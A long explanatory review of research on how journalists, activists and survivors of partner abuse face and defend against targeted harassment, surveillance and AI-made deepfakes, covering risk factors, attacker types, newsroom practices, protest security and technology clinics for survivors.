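# Protecting journalists, activists and abuse survivors from AI-assisted harassment

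## Who is at high risk, and what is targeted harassment?

Targeted harassment is hostile conduct aimed at a chosen person to frighten, shame, silence or control them. It is older than the internet and usually involves insults, threats, exposed secrets and lies. In the past few years, attackers have also begun using generative AI, software that produces text, pictures, voices and video on request. Journalists, activists and people whose partners abuse them have particular reason to worry about this, because someone may want to hurt them in particular.

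The Argentine journalist Julia Mengolini, who runs the radio station Futurock, is one example. During the 2023 election campaign, she said on a television comedy programme that Javier Milei, then a presidential candidate, was in love with his sister. In 2025, with Milei in office, his supporters circulated an AI-made video that paired Mengolini romantically with her brother, and a second video depicted the two having sex. Milei posted about her 93 times in one weekend, by the count she gave the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ) in *Argentinian journalist waiting to fight President Milei in court*. The Buenos Aires Herald reported in *Milei, trolls target Argentine journalist with smear campaign* that he shared several posts from the campaign. She and her family received threats of death and gender-based violence, according to *Julia MENGOLINI*, a case summary by the writers' association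 PEN International. Other users can no longer find her X account, which has 250,000 followers, and she does not know why. She has filed a complaint against Milei and more than 20 people around him. He has filed complaints against her too, and the newspaper Página 12 reported in November that the courts had revived one (*La Justicia revivió una denuncia de Milei contra Mengolini por “injurias”*, 2026).

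### At-risk users

Mengolini is what security researchers call an at-risk user. Warford, Matthews and colleagues (2021), in *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge", a label for papers that organise a research field), use the term for anyone whose work, identity, whereabouts or relationships expose them to more digital danger than most people face. They criticised the habit of designing security for an average user. They screened 6,428 papers from eight computer-science conferences, added a dozen from elsewhere, and ended with 85, on groups as different as refugees, schoolteachers, sex workers and hospital staff. In these papers they found ten circumstances that recur from group to group and raise the danger.

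Three of the ten risk factors come from the society around a person: hostile law or politics, oppression or stigma, and social expectations. For example, some women in South Asia share their phones with relatives because their families expect it. Three more come from relationships: a personal tie to the attacker, reliance on someone else for care or help, and access to other people at risk. The other four are personal circumstances: prominence, a shortage of money or time, accessibility needs that technology doesn't meet, and access to something an attacker wants.

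Reporters are at risk because they are prominent, but also because they can lead an attacker to a source or hold leaked documents and financial records. Activists more often face threats from the state. In 2019 the Sudanese government shut off the country's entire mobile data network to make protest harder to organise. Survivors of partner abuse are usually at risk mainly because of their tie to the attacker, who may have handled their phone for years and can force them to reveal passwords. Abusers also target the children's devices and accounts to regain access to the parent.

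The factors compound, and the effect of prominence matters a good deal for harassment. Danger that comes from society mostly falls on a whole group at once, which Warford and colleagues call diffuse targeting. Prominence and personal ties bring focused targeting, in which an attacker pursues one particular person, often with great determination. Many transgender people meet hostility online, for example, but a well-known transgender activist can also face a hate campaign aimed at her personally. Lack of money doesn't change the attack itself but makes it harder to cope with. Poorer survivors of partner abuse had particular difficulty protecting their own digital lives and their children's.

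The framework classifies risk factors but doesn't estimate how likely someone is to be harassed. A local reporter may have four of the ten factors and never receive a threat. The 85 papers are also heavily skewed towards Western participants, especially Americans, so a factor may be missing for some group because researchers didn't ask about it. All of the papers describe who was at risk before today's text and image generators were publicly released.

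### Attackers and their means

A person can be at high risk without being under attack. The standard reference on the attacks themselves is *SoK*, a 2021 paper by Thomas, Akhawe and colleagues that reviews more than 150 research papers and news reports. *SoK* defines online hate and harassment by the attacker's intent to harm the target emotionally or to control them. The attacker can be a spouse, a classmate, a politician or a mob of thousands. The definition includes attacks on whole groups, such as hate speech against a minority. Targeted harassment is the narrower case of an attack on one person.

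The usual way of fighting online crime doesn't work well against harassers because their intent is different. Fraudsters need to make money, so banks and investigators can make fraud unprofitable, which removes the reason for most of the fake accounts and spam behind it. Harassers want to cause harm, and Thomas and colleagues found no comparable way to disrupt them.

Harassers may not need anyone to believe a deepfake (an AI-made imitation of a real person). *Dealing with Deepfakes* (2026), a guide by Reporters Without Borders (RSF), separates three uses of deepfakes against journalists. Scammers use a familiar journalist's face to sell a product. Propagandists make journalists appear to say things they never said, as in a fabricated 2023 audio clip in which the Slovak reporter Monika Todova seemed to plot to rig an election. Harassers want to humiliate, and a picture of a journalist as a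 pig does that as well as a convincing one. The same is true of fake sexual videos. The one of Mengolini humiliates her even if viewers know it is false.

Security specialists assess the dangers a particular person faces by writing a threat model, which states who may attack, what the attacker wants and can do, and what stands in the way. Researchers who study at-risk groups often base theirs on interviews. This is sensible, since guesses based on what a technology can do can easily be wrong. For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India around the 2024 elections. The fact-checkers, journalists and officials among them had expected mainly deceptive fakes of candidates and events, but had seen comparatively few.

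For journalists, activists and abuse survivors, three attackers cover most of the ground.

| | A crowd of strangers | A state or its contractors | A partner or former partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who attacks? | People who have mostly never met the target, often anonymous, with a shared grievance | Security services, officials, and the firms or groups that work for them | Someone who shares, or once shared, the target's home, bed, bills or children |
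| Why? | To punish the target or drive them offline | To silence the target, find their contacts and warn others off | To keep control, or to regain it after a separation |
| With what means? | Public photographs and records, numbers, throwaway accounts | Interception, seizure of devices, pressure on phone companies and platforms, prosecution | The target's phone, passwords, private pictures and daily habits |
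| Against what barrier? | Platform rules, a home address that is hard to find, the effort each attack takes | Encryption, independent courts, publicity | Very little in a shared home; after a separation, new accounts and devices, court orders, support services |

After the Australian activist Caitlin Roper's organisation campaigned against rape-themed video games, strangers sent her deepfakes and death threats and published her home address (Delaney, 2026, *Countless strangers wanted Caitlin dead for doing a 'good deed'*). Strangers can do this without any special access to the victim. A state has more access than any crowd, and its threats can also end in detention. Activists and reporters rarely know enough about surveillance to keep up with it.

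An abusive partner may have no technical skill. Most security design assumes that each phone has one user and that only the owner knows the password, but neither assumption holds when an abuser lives in the same house. Moving out does not always end the abuser's access, and some survivors learned after the separation that the abuser was still opening their photographs through an online backup.

In practice, harassment by individuals, crowds and governments overlaps. One man frightened his former partner by setting up dating profiles in her name and sending strangers to her home and workplace. Mengolini's attackers looked like a crowd, but her complaint alleges that public money paid for the network and that the president led it. No judge had taken up the case when CPJ interviewed her. Whether her allegations are true affects what could protect her, because a platform can suspend a few hundred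 abusive accounts but has much less power over a government that can pay for new ones.

### Forms of attack

Thomas and colleagues sort attacks by what each requires of the attacker. This works well because it helps people see where they could interrupt an attack.

Abusive messages include insults, sexual harassment and threats of violence. An attacker needs only a way to reach the target or an audience. Volume makes the abuse worse, because a "dogpile" of hundreds or thousands of replies, or a program that sends thousands of texts to one phone, buries the messages the target needs to see. People under repeated abuse sometimes delete their accounts, which may be what the attacker wanted.

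Doxxing is the publication of someone's home address, phone number or other private details so that others can reach them. The attacker must first get this information from a data breach, a public record, a hacked account or a former friend. A study of more than 4,500 cases by Snyder and colleagues, cited by Thomas and colleagues, found that 90% exposed a postal address and 60% a phone number. Doxxing often invites other people to harass the target, so the person who publishes an address may not be the one who turns up at the door.

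Non-consensual intimate imagery means sexual or nude pictures of a person, real or generated, that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. Thomas and colleagues classify real pictures as leaked content and synthetic ones as impersonation, because a leak requires access to a private image and a fake requires an audience to deceive. This division made sense in 2021, but it fits badly with the harassers RSF describes, who aren't trying to fool anyone. It also separates real pictures from synthetic ones, though the person shown may experience both in much the same way. An attacker can extort someone by threatening to publish either kind.

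Impersonation in the strict sense covers fake profiles, forged chat messages, emails from a spoofed address and websites that appear to be the target's own. The dating profiles the former partner set up are an example, and they damaged the woman's reputation and put her in physical danger.

Two further forms of harassment work by deceiving someone with authority. In mass reporting, many people file false complaints about an account so that the platform suspends it. A far-right group in Israel did this to a rival on Facebook and also reported pictures of his children. The target usually sees only the result. Mengolini has no way to find out whether her account vanished because of false complaints, a decision by X or a fault. In swatting, a caller falsely reports an emergency, such as a murder or a bomb, at the target's address, and armed police arrive. The FBI counted roughly 400 such cases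 in the United States in 2013, and one in 2017 ended in a death.

Account takeover and surveillance depend on access to the target's accounts or devices, which is why they are so common in partner abuse. In an account takeover, the attacker logs in as the target and can read, post and delete messages or change the password. One abuser deleted the replies to his partner's job applications so that she would stay short of money. Surveillance may involve spyware on a phone, a tracker in a car or a shared login, and the attacker generally wants it to go unnoticed. Unlike someone who receives a threat, the target may have nothing to save or report, and may not know that anyone is watching.

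In a survey that Thomas and colleagues ran in 22 countries, 65% of people who reported any online abuse named one or two kinds. Mengolini, by contrast, faced death threats, a flood of hostile posts and fake sexual video in a single campaign.

### Generative models and the protections against their misuse

A generative model is a program that has learned patterns from a very large collection of text, images or sound and produces new material of the same kind on request. Daepp and colleagues note that most people can no longer tell the results from the real thing. Nudification means using such a model to turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude or sexual image.

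A hosted model runs on its maker's computers, so the company can inspect users' requests, block some of them and close accounts. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, which are the files that hold what the model learned in training. A harasser can then run the model on a private computer, where its maker can't see the requests, and can alter it.

In a refusal, a model declines a request because it looks harmful, such as a request for a nude picture of a named colleague. Developers train models to refuse, and they can add separate filters to hosted models. A harmless request can look harmful, and a harmful one can look harmless. An abuse survivor who asks how spyware hides on a phone may use nearly the same words as an abuser who wants to install it. If the model refuses to help the survivor, that is a false refusal. An abuser refused by one model may switch to another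 that complies, which is called displacement.

Companies and governments now offer three kinds of protection to people under attack. Refusals come earliest, before the fake picture or threatening message exists. Platform safeguards apply once the material reaches a social network or messaging service. They include blocking, reporting tools, filters and hash matching, which stops copies of a known image by comparing short digital fingerprints instead of the pictures themselves. Trusted flaggers are organisations whose reports of illegal or harmful content a platform must handle first, or has agreed to. A target can turn to them when an ordinary report has gone unanswered.

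## How do journalists and activists protect themselves?

Most of what researchers know about how journalists and activists protect themselves comes from interviews, usually with ten to thirty people. The interviews deal mainly with surveillance, hacking and keeping sources secret, and much less with crowds that insult, threaten or dox someone. These dangers overlap, since a stolen password or a seized phone can give a harasser private pictures, addresses and names. But encrypting messages does not stop people from sending a reporter thousands of death threats.

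### Reporters and their sources

McGregor, Charters and colleagues (2015), in *Investigating the Computer Security Practices and Needs of Journalists*, interviewed 15 journalists employed by six news organisations in France and the United States. They asked each journalist to describe how they had dealt with a source for a recent story. All 15 used the phone and unencrypted email. Five regularly used encrypted chat. Four regularly used encrypted email, and another four had tried it but didn't use it. Nobody reported using SecureDrop, which lets sources send documents to a newsroom anonymously.

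Improvised methods were more popular. Eight journalists used code names in their notes or messages, seven met people in person, and six kept sensitive matters out of notes and emails. One reached a government source by phoning the assistant at the source's previous job and leaving a false name that the source recognised.

The reporters rarely insisted on better tools because the source usually chose the channel, and they didn't want to make it harder for people to talk to them. Some also hesitated to tell a source which app was safe, since the source might understand the danger better than they did. The most vulnerable sources, such as people involved in the criminal justice system, often had the least access to technology. Anonymous tools also made stories harder to check, because the reporter didn't know who was speaking. McGregor and colleagues point to earlier research in Vietnam, where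 keeping in touch with sources could also come before security.

These habits also affect reporters' own safety. All 15 reporters used at least one personal device or account to communicate with sources, so a single theft could expose both their work and their family life. While one of them was covering government scandals, his work phones were tapped, his laptop was stolen from his home, and he received letters threatening his life and his family's.

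Many reporters believe that nobody would bother to attack them. McGregor and Watkins, in *Security by Obscurity*, found this belief among journalists with very different levels of experience and technical knowledge. They attribute it partly to a poor understanding of how communication systems work. Henrichsen's slide presentation *Journalism on the Front Line* (2026) describes the same belief in research with 79 journalists, editors, technologists, lawyers, academics and students. It also describes newsrooms that feel safe because they have not yet had a breach, a doxxing or a swatting. "Something really bad needs to happen for people to take it seriously," said one local journalist.

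Waiting for something bad to happen is especially harmful with harassment, because a newsroom can reset a stolen password but can't make strangers forget a reporter's home address. In a 2024 survey of Washington news organisations by Henrichsen and colleagues, 66% said their journalists had experienced safety or security problems in the previous five years. That figure doesn't measure an individual reporter's risk, since a single incident is enough for even a large newsroom to be counted.

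Some reporters know the dangers but stop trying to use security tools, which change quickly and come with many caveats. A report in the Columbia Journalism Review describes this as "security nihilism."

### The Panama Papers

Nearly 400 journalists around the world followed strict security rules for about a year while working on the Panama Papers, a leak of 11.5 million documents about the offshore business of the law firm Mossack Fonseca. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), a non-profit network, ran the project and published the first stories in April 2016. *When the Weakest Link is Strong* (McGregor, Watkins et al., 2017) draws on a survey of 118 of the journalists, who worked in 58 countries, and interviews with five people who shaped the project's systems.

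Before the project, almost half of the journalists had never used PGP, a program that encrypts email, or had never heard of it. About as many had never used or heard of two-factor login, which asks for a second proof of identity on top of the password. ICIJ eventually made both compulsory, and anyone who refused to set up PGP lost access to the shared forum. Yet 63% of the journalists rated the rules on the easy side of a seven-point scale, and only 10% chose the two hardest points.

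The interviews suggest several reasons. Reporters needed the document search and other tools to do their work, and 83% called them essential. ICIJ staff helped people who lost a phone or forgot how to log in, and the organisation once bought phones for journalists who had none to use for the second login step. Members who brought in a colleague had to make sure the colleague followed the rules. One team also encrypted every message about the project, even about meeting times, so nobody had to decide which messages were sensitive.

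This is the most encouraging case in the research, though it has weaknesses. ICIJ ran the survey itself and about a third of the outside journalists answered, so those who struggled may be underrepresented. The staff knew of no breach, but they never found out why one partner's computer had sent strange requests to their systems. McGregor and colleagues had no similar project with looser rules for comparison, so they can't say which measures mattered most. Still, the survey shows that many reporters with little security experience will use awkward tools if an institution requires them, teaches them and makes them worth the trouble.

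In one way, harassment is a harder problem than the one the Panama Papers reporters faced. They had to keep a secret until a set date, whereas a reporter under attack has already published under her own name, and the attack has no set end.

### Newsrooms and freelancers since 2024

Most journalists have much less help than that. The Center for News, Technology & Innovation surveyed 433 journalists in 63 countries in late 2024. According to *Journalists Who Face High Risks Require Better Security Practices to Provide News*, 37% said they faced high risks, but these journalists were no more likely than the others to take protective measures. They also felt less comfortable discussing safety with colleagues, although large majorities of both groups were comfortable. The survey doesn't explain this difference, but reporters in danger may be more isolated, or they may have good reason to be careful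 about whom they tell.

People's own estimates of their security skills are a poor guide to what they know. In CNTI's *Journalists & Cyber Threats* (2026), 23% of surveyed journalists said they were very confident that they could recognise a cyber threat, and 50% said they were fairly confident. For *First be safe* (2024), researchers in Germany offered 23 free one-day training sessions to 230 journalists, observed the sessions, and surveyed participants beforehand and four months later. Most participants had said that they could create a secure password, but misconceptions about passwords came up repeatedly in the sessions. Many also considered WhatsApp insecure and didn't know that, like the messaging app Signal, it encrypts messages end to end.

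Four months after the training, 57% of those who replied had tried new software for security reasons, most often a password manager. The share who felt safe or fairly safe online had risen from 59% to 76%. Only 142 people answered the later survey, and the researchers had no untrained group for comparison. People who feel safer may not be safer, and a journalist who feels safe may take more risks. Still, the training got many people to try something, which the general warnings of the previous decade had mostly failed to do.

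In the German study, 78% of freelancers felt very free to choose their own digital tools, compared with 18% of permanent staff, but freelancers are also solely responsible for their own security. Staff have more support in principle, but more than half of all participants didn't know, or weren't sure, what their employer did about digital security. When the official tools don't suit the work, some staff quietly use others, which the IT department can't monitor.

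Reporters and their employers don't always want the same protection. Seven of the 15 journalists in the 2015 interviews said their employer could control their work computer. One had silently disabled the employer's remote access because he was worried about privacy. McGregor, Roesner and Caine later interviewed 15 journalists and 14 editors and technologists for *Individual versus Organizational Computer Security and Privacy Concerns in Journalism* (2016), and found that the concerns of individuals and their organisations sometimes conflict.

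The 2015 researchers deliberately left out freelancers to study the employer's role, and they expected freelancers to behave differently. Freelancers, small outlets, exiled journalists and journalists outside the West often lack the means to adopt protective technology, according to CNTI's primer. Henrichsen describes one inexpensive kind of help, the "security champion", a colleague who cares about security and shares what they know. Trainers look for these people desk by desk, because a team is more likely to listen to one of its own members. Freelancers usually don't belong to a desk, so they have to find such a colleague elsewhere.

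### Activists whose opponent is the state

Many activists face an opponent who can arrest them, which changes what they need to protect. For *Social Engineering Attacks on Government Opponents* (2017), Marczak and Paxson interviewed 30 people between 2014 and 2016. They were activists in two Gulf countries, Gulf activists living abroad, journalists at an outlet covering the Horn of Africa from abroad, and staff of a global human rights organisation. Marczak and Paxson also inspected interviewees' phones and computers, so they didn't rely only on what people told them.

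Twenty-eight of the 30 people believed that at least one government might be targeting them, but many lacked basic protections. Of the 28 phones inspected, 19 had no encryption and nine had no password. Seventeen people had no plan for losing their phone, and 12 had no plan for regaining a lost account. Only nine had received formal training. The phone figures are about ten years old, and newer phones encrypt by default. This is close to Marczak and Paxson's recommendation to make such protections mandatory where this causes little inconvenience.

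Better phones don't prevent deception. Government hackers often begin by sending a link or file in a message that seems to come from a friend or familiar organisation. Twenty-five of the 30 interviewees said they checked such messages before opening anything. Most of them looked at who had sent the message, and only six checked another way, such as by phoning the supposed sender. Checking the sender's name doesn't help if the attacker has created a lookalike account or taken over the friend's real one. Most of the interviewees were certain that governments used the accounts of arrested activists in this way.

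One man told the researchers that repeated attacks had given him an intuition for malicious messages. A few weeks later he opened a file from an account that imitated a friend's. The file was harmless, but a link in the email led to a site with spyware, and he escaped infection only because he hadn't gone far enough on the site.

Precautions sometimes backfired or came too late. One activist had set his phone to erase itself after five wrong passwords. When the police arrested him, they entered five wrong passwords and he lost all his data. Another switched on a virtual private network (VPN), which hides internet traffic from the local network, just before he published each blog post, but by then his blogging app had already sent his password unprotected. Some had stopped using Tor, which conceals a user's location by passing traffic through several computers, because it was slow or kept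 crashing. One found it too complex and said that such tools suited only full-time activists.

### Protection in groups

For account recovery, one Gulf activist group gave its passwords to a trusted person outside the country, who could change them if necessary. The police couldn't easily reach that person, but anyone who did would have had every password. Most newer research on protest movements describes similar arrangements, in which people's safety depends on one another's actions.

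During the Sudanese revolution of 2018 and 2019, protesters assumed that the police would arrest some of them and take their phones. *Information Security in Small-Scale Protests* (Mbabazi and Jensen, 2026) summarises a study by Daffalla and colleagues of how protesters dealt with this risk. They liked apps with live location tracking, which could show when something had happened to someone. They also wanted to be able to delete messages from group chats and remove members whom they suspected the police had caught. Warford and colleagues report that activists met newcomers face to face, or relied on someone both sides trusted, before adding them to a sensitive chat.

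Protesters in Hong Kong organised on the messaging app Telegram in 2019 and 2020. *Collective Information Security in Large-Scale Urban Protests* (2021) is based on interviews with 11 of them. The protesters used pseudonyms and chose their tactics through anonymous polls in large groups. People were more willing to follow a plan they had helped to choose. The movement had no formal leaders for the police to arrest, but group administrators did much of the leading. In both Sudan and Hong Kong, an app's security depended heavily on who was in the group and how quickly others acted when someone disappeared.

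Activists in small movements have fewer people to hide among. Mbabazi and Jensen studied Ugandan climate activists, most of them students, who protest against an oil pipeline from Uganda to Tanzania. One of the researchers spent five weeks in Kampala in July and August 2024 and interviewed 13 activists. Police had arrested or detained all 11 who had protested in public. During her stay, police arrested 47 people at one pipeline protest and 18 at another, and unknown people raided the offices of an organisation that some of the activists belonged to.

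The activists' precautions went well beyond their phones. They lived in temporary accommodation to keep their home address secret, varied their routines and transport, and gave false personal details at public facilities and to the police. They told each member only what they needed to know, so that anyone arrested couldn't reveal much. They put little trust in secure apps. Only 22% of Ugandans use the internet, and mobile data costs more there than almost anywhere else. Participants preferred to message the researcher on WhatsApp, which they already had. Each activist also made their own safety decisions, unlike in Hong Kong or in Kenya, where protesters responded to abductions in 2024 with collective measures.

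A study of thirteen people can't show how common these practices are among Ugandan activists, but it can reveal reasons that a questionnaire would probably miss, such as the price of data. Mbabazi and Jensen found some participants through others, and Marczak and Paxson relied on trusted activists and their own contacts. Such recruitment tends to produce people from the same circles who have learned the same habits. It also tends to miss people who are in prison or in hiding, or who gave up journalism or activism because of harassment, although they might know best which precautions failed. CNTI's survey covers many more countries, but 59% of its answers came from Mexico, Nigeria and the United States.

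The Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network of digital rights groups, published *Global Information Society Watch 2026 Special edition* (2026), which contains seven thematic and 13 country reports on women human rights defenders, mostly in the global South. One thematic report draws on research in Brazil, Ecuador, India, the Philippines, Uganda and Tanzania. The contributors describe gendered and caste-based attacks, surveillance, internet shutdowns and laws turned against activists. APC concludes that when the systems around people are designed to break their trust, they can only think properly about security together. The reports argue for policy changes and don't measure which protections work. They do help show the limits of group protection, since activists who are careful in a group chat can still be prosecuted.

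### Visibility and expert advice

Secrecy is of limited use to people whose work is public. Across the groups that Warford and colleagues reviewed, one of the most common forms of protection was distancing, or using technology less and posting less about oneself. Distancing makes it harder for reporters to find sources and readers online, and for activists to bring people to a protest. The Ugandan activists had to plan in secret and then protest in public, where the police could see them.

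Warford and colleagues describe activists who make the opposite choice and deliberately merge their public and private identities, so that an opponent who leaks their beliefs or connections reveals nothing new. This weakens blackmail that depends on a secret, but it doesn't stop someone from inventing material, as the makers of the fake video of Julia Mengolini did.

Harassment can also make people less visible without their choosing it. *The Chilling* (2025), a study of journalists' conversations on social media, found that journalists took longer to respond after toxic replies. It interprets the delay as a chilling effect and warns that journalists may eventually leave a platform or stop talking to their audience. The delay isn't clear evidence of fear, since a journalist could also have been busy reporting accounts or letting an argument cool. The study suggests that platforms could let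 journalists hold back replies or admit only users with a record of civil messages. Either would let journalists stay public while reading less abuse.

Expert advice usually begins with a threat model, an assessment of the risks a person faces. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, an American non-profit that trains journalists, tells them to start this way. Harassment and doxxing are now among its most requested training topics. RSF's *Responding to Deepfakes (3/3)* (2026) is aimed at newsrooms. It recommends that a member of staff watch for journalists' names online, and that the newsroom collect contacts and reporting procedures for the main platforms before a crisis. It also recommends that lawyers learn which laws apply and that the outlet mark its genuine content so people can tell it from fakes. RSF argues that someone else should do part of the work of collecting and reporting fakes,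 because handling hundreds of them takes a lot of time and harms the journalist's mental health.

This fits the Panama Papers project, where an institution took on much of the burden. It also explains a large part of the gap between advice and practice, because most people have no such institution. A freelancer has no legal department and nobody to watch for mentions of her name. Activists can turn to digital security helplines and to comrades, who may be under the same attack. Even among CNTI's respondents, four in ten lacked confidence that their organisation could deal with online abuse of its staff.

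Much of the remaining reluctance to follow safety advice comes from what people would lose by following it. Ignoring advice can be reasonable when following it means losing sources, readers or supporters immediately for an uncertain benefit later. None of these studies measured whether people who took a precaution were harassed less afterwards, so even good advice rests on experience and argument. Some precautions involve much smaller losses than others. A reporter loses no readers by keeping her home address out of public records, but she may lose most of them by closing a public account.

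## How do survivors of partner abuse protect themselves?

Keeping a home address out of public records can help protect a reporter, but it doesn't protect a survivor from a former partner who lived there. An abusive partner may also know the survivor's password, have bought the phone and still pay the bill, and so may be able to pass the same security checks as the survivor.

Technology-facilitated abuse is the use of phones, other devices and accounts by a current or former partner to watch, control or harm someone. Much of the detailed evidence comes from New York City. For *A Stalker's Paradise*, Freed, Palmer and colleagues (2018) held 11 focus groups with 39 survivors and interviewed 50 professionals, including social workers, lawyers and police officers, who had served hundreds more. They found participants through the city's Family Justice Centers, where survivors can get legal, housing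 and other help. All 39 survivors were women, and only one said she still lived with her abuser.

### An attacker who can log in

The participants described 27 kinds of attack, most of which needed no special skill. Twenty people described abusers who had bought the devices their victims used, and 27 described abusers who controlled their victims' accounts, often through a family phone plan. One survivor asked the phone company to change the name on her number, but the company refused because the contract was in her husband's name. In at least ten cases the abuser had given a phone to a child, which helped him find out what was happening in a home he no longer lived in. If he has a legal right to contact the child, the mother may have no right to take the phone away.

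Abusers usually got passwords in ordinary ways. Twenty-eight participants described victims who shared their passwords while the relationship was good, as a sign of trust. Some abusers later threatened violence or eviction to get new passwords. Others guessed them, or reset the account by answering its security questions, since a husband is likely to know his wife's school or first pet. Two-factor login, which protected the Panama Papers reporters, can also help the abuser. One man took over a woman's Facebook account and registered his own phone number, so the codes she needed to recover it went to him.

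Freed and colleagues call an attacker who uses only the ordinary screens and buttons of the user interface (UI) a "UI-bound adversary". He logs in as the victim and does only what she could do herself. A software company can't stop him by patching a flaw, because he doesn't exploit one.

Fifteen participants suspected spyware, but Freed and colleagues heard of only three cases in which anyone had confirmed it. Abusers more often followed victims with features for finding a lost phone or keeping track of children, and the researchers heard 47 accounts of location tracking. Security researchers call such apps "dual-use" because they also have a legitimate purpose. Some women who couldn't work out how the abuser knew where they were came to think of his knowledge as almost magical.

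These counts combine survivors with professionals, who may have been describing one client or many. They show that people in the field are familiar with an attack, but not what share of survivors experience it.

After a separation, abusers relied more on messages and public humiliation. Participants described victims who received more than 200 texts or 160 calls in a day, and threats in private code that a stranger or a platform's filter would not recognise. Twenty-five participants had experience with abusers exposing or threatening to expose intimate images. Some images showed other women whom the abuser passed off as the victim, which image generators have since made easier to do.

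### Forums where abusers compare methods

Anyone who wants to spy on a partner can find instructions online. *The Tools and Tactics Used in Intimate Partner Surveillance* (Tseng, Bellini and colleagues, 2020) is based on more than 200,000 posts from five public English-language forums, three for people dealing with infidelity and two about spyware. The spyware forums were almost entirely advertising. On one, a single account took part in 95% of the threads, and 94% of its posts were the same advertisement.

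The researchers set those two forums aside and read 250 randomly chosen threads from each of the other three. Of these 750 threads, 370 discussed using technology to spy on a partner. The share ranged from 18% on a general support forum on Reddit to 78% on a forum about "investigative equipment".

In about a third of the 370 threads, other members encouraged the person asking for help to start spying or to spy more. In one, a user asked for emotional support after a painful discovery, and an hour later someone suggested a hidden voice recorder, spyware and a search of the partner's emails. Members warned in only a handful of threads that spying could ruin a relationship or lead to a criminal record. Some users had come to the forums on the advice of a therapist or another professional.

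The suggested methods fell into four groups: tools that require physical access to the partner's belongings, tools that work from a distance, tricks and pressure, and hired detectives. Many depended on something the couple shared, such as a phone plan, an online backup or a car. Tseng and colleagues believe that some of the methods were new to people who help victims, and they passed their findings to a clinic for survivors. They couldn't tell from the posts how many people followed the advice, and they couldn't see private groups, where members might speak more openly.

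Bellini's *Abusive Partner Perspectives on Technology Abuse* combines seven research projects in which 152 abusive partners talked about their misuse of technology. Their accounts suggest that they differed in how aware they were of this misuse, how deliberate it was and how able they were to stop. A warning on a forum might therefore deter someone who hasn't thought of spying as abuse, but it probably wouldn't deter someone who wants to frighten his partner.

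### What survivors do on their own

Matthews, Woelfer and colleagues (2017), in *Stories from survivors*, used interviews with 15 people to divide survivors' experiences into three phases: physical control, when the abuser can reach the survivor and her devices; escape, when she is leaving; and life apart. They found that survivors' technology practices and difficulties change from phase to phase, so a precaution that works once a survivor lives apart from her abuser may not work while they live together.

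While an abuser has physical control, a survivor may be able to hide very little. Nine survivors in the New York focus groups said their abusers had found and deleted evidence they had collected. One had kept a journal of her abuser's violence on her phone. He told her the phone needed an update, forced her to give him the password and erased the journal.

One of the first things professionals recommend to women who are leaving an abuser is a new phone that he doesn't own. Many can't afford one because he has been paying for everything. A case worker described the dilemma of a client whose abuser could cut off her phone if she left, and whose sick grandmother knew only that number.

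After separating, many survivors ask a court for an order of protection, which forbids the abuser to contact them. Some abusers then write from fake profiles or through services that disguise their number, and the survivor has to prove who sent the messages. Sixteen participants said victims often felt they had no choice but to close all their social media accounts, an extreme form of the distancing that journalists and activists practise. The abuser can still post about the survivor, and mutual friends who do not know about the abuse may pass on news of the survivor. At least seven survivors said their abuser always got back in, whatever new accounts they opened.

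Survivors also exchange privacy and security tips online. Roxanne Leitão studied these exchanges on three forums for victims, in work summarised in It Will Never Work in Theory's *Technology-Facilitated Intimate Partner Abuse* (2021). Some people now ask chatbots instead, and *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) assesses the answers. Advice from strangers or software can be technically correct and still get someone hurt, the danger named in the title of *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (2026), a study of online support for survivors.

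### Why an obvious fix can be dangerous

If a woman finds her former husband's laptop logged in to her email, disconnecting it and changing the password may alert him. When he can no longer read her messages, he may guess that she has discovered him. An abuser who is used to knowing where she is and whom she talks to may try to regain that control in person.

The list of connected devices or the spyware on a survivor's phone may be her best evidence for an order of protection or a custody case. She may lose that evidence if she disconnects a device or resets the phone without photographing the screen first.

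Leaving everything as it is can be just as dangerous. One case manager in New York described an abuser who tracked his partner's phone to the building where she was getting help and kicked in the front door. A paralegal told the researchers who designed the city's technology clinic that in some cases it would be better to leave spyware on a phone, and in others to remove it immediately. The right choice depends on the abuser's history and whether the survivor has somewhere safe to go, which the writer of a general guide can't know.

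The evidence for escalation comes mainly from survivors and the people who work with them. None of these studies measured how often changing a password led to violence, or how often keeping the old one did. Planning first still usually makes sense, because a survivor can change her password a few days later but can't undo an attack that the change provokes. The case for waiting is much weaker when someone is already in immediate danger.

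### A consultation at a technology clinic

Technology clinics aim to help survivors make this decision. At a clinic, a trained volunteer or researcher looks at a survivor's devices and accounts with her. Havron, Freed and colleagues developed the method in New York and described it in *Clinical Computer Security for Victims of Intimate Partner Violence* (2019). They refined it over two months in 14 focus groups with 56 professionals, then tried it with 44 survivors at the Family Justice Centers over six months.

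A social worker, lawyer or other professional who knows the client's history refers her to the consultants. They introduce themselves by first name only, because spyware on her phone might be recording the conversation. They first ask what worries her most. Her answer may be vague, such as that the phone is "hacked" or makes strange noises.

They then go through the points on a questionnaire that she hasn't already raised, such as whether the abuser could guess her passwords, who pays for the phone, and whether the children take their devices along when they visit him. The professionals in the focus groups had asked for more questions about children, and in several cases the abuser had probably gained access through a child's device.

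Next, the consultants draw a "technograph", a map of the people, devices and accounts in the client's life. Havron and colleagues show why it is needed with "Carol", an invented client based on many real ones. Carol has a new iPhone, an old one that her former husband bought, an iPad he gave the children, and the children's two Android phones. The children live with him part of the time. He once took over her email account by changing its recovery details. She needs social media for her job in sales. The lines between these items can reveal an easily overlooked route into an account. For example, if a child's phone can receive the login codes for the mother's iCloud account, anyone holding that phone may be able to get in.

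The consultants then connect her phones and tablets to a computer and use a program called ISDi to list the installed apps and flag risky ones. ISDi also detects whether someone has removed the device's built-in restrictions, which can allow more powerful spyware to run. It doesn't open messages or photographs. Before using ISDi with clients, the researchers tested whether an abuser could notice the scan. Five of the six spyware programs they tested gave no sign of it. With the sixth, a technically skilled abuser could have found a record that the phone had been connected by USB and might have become suspicious.

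A scan can't show whether someone is using a stolen password, so the client and consultant also go through her account settings. Google, Apple and Facebook have pages that list the devices logged in to an account. *Is my phone hacked?* (Freed, Havron and colleagues, 2019) analysed the consultations of 31 clients in the same field trial, none of whom had known about these pages. One woman recognised a "trusted" computer on her list as her abuser's.

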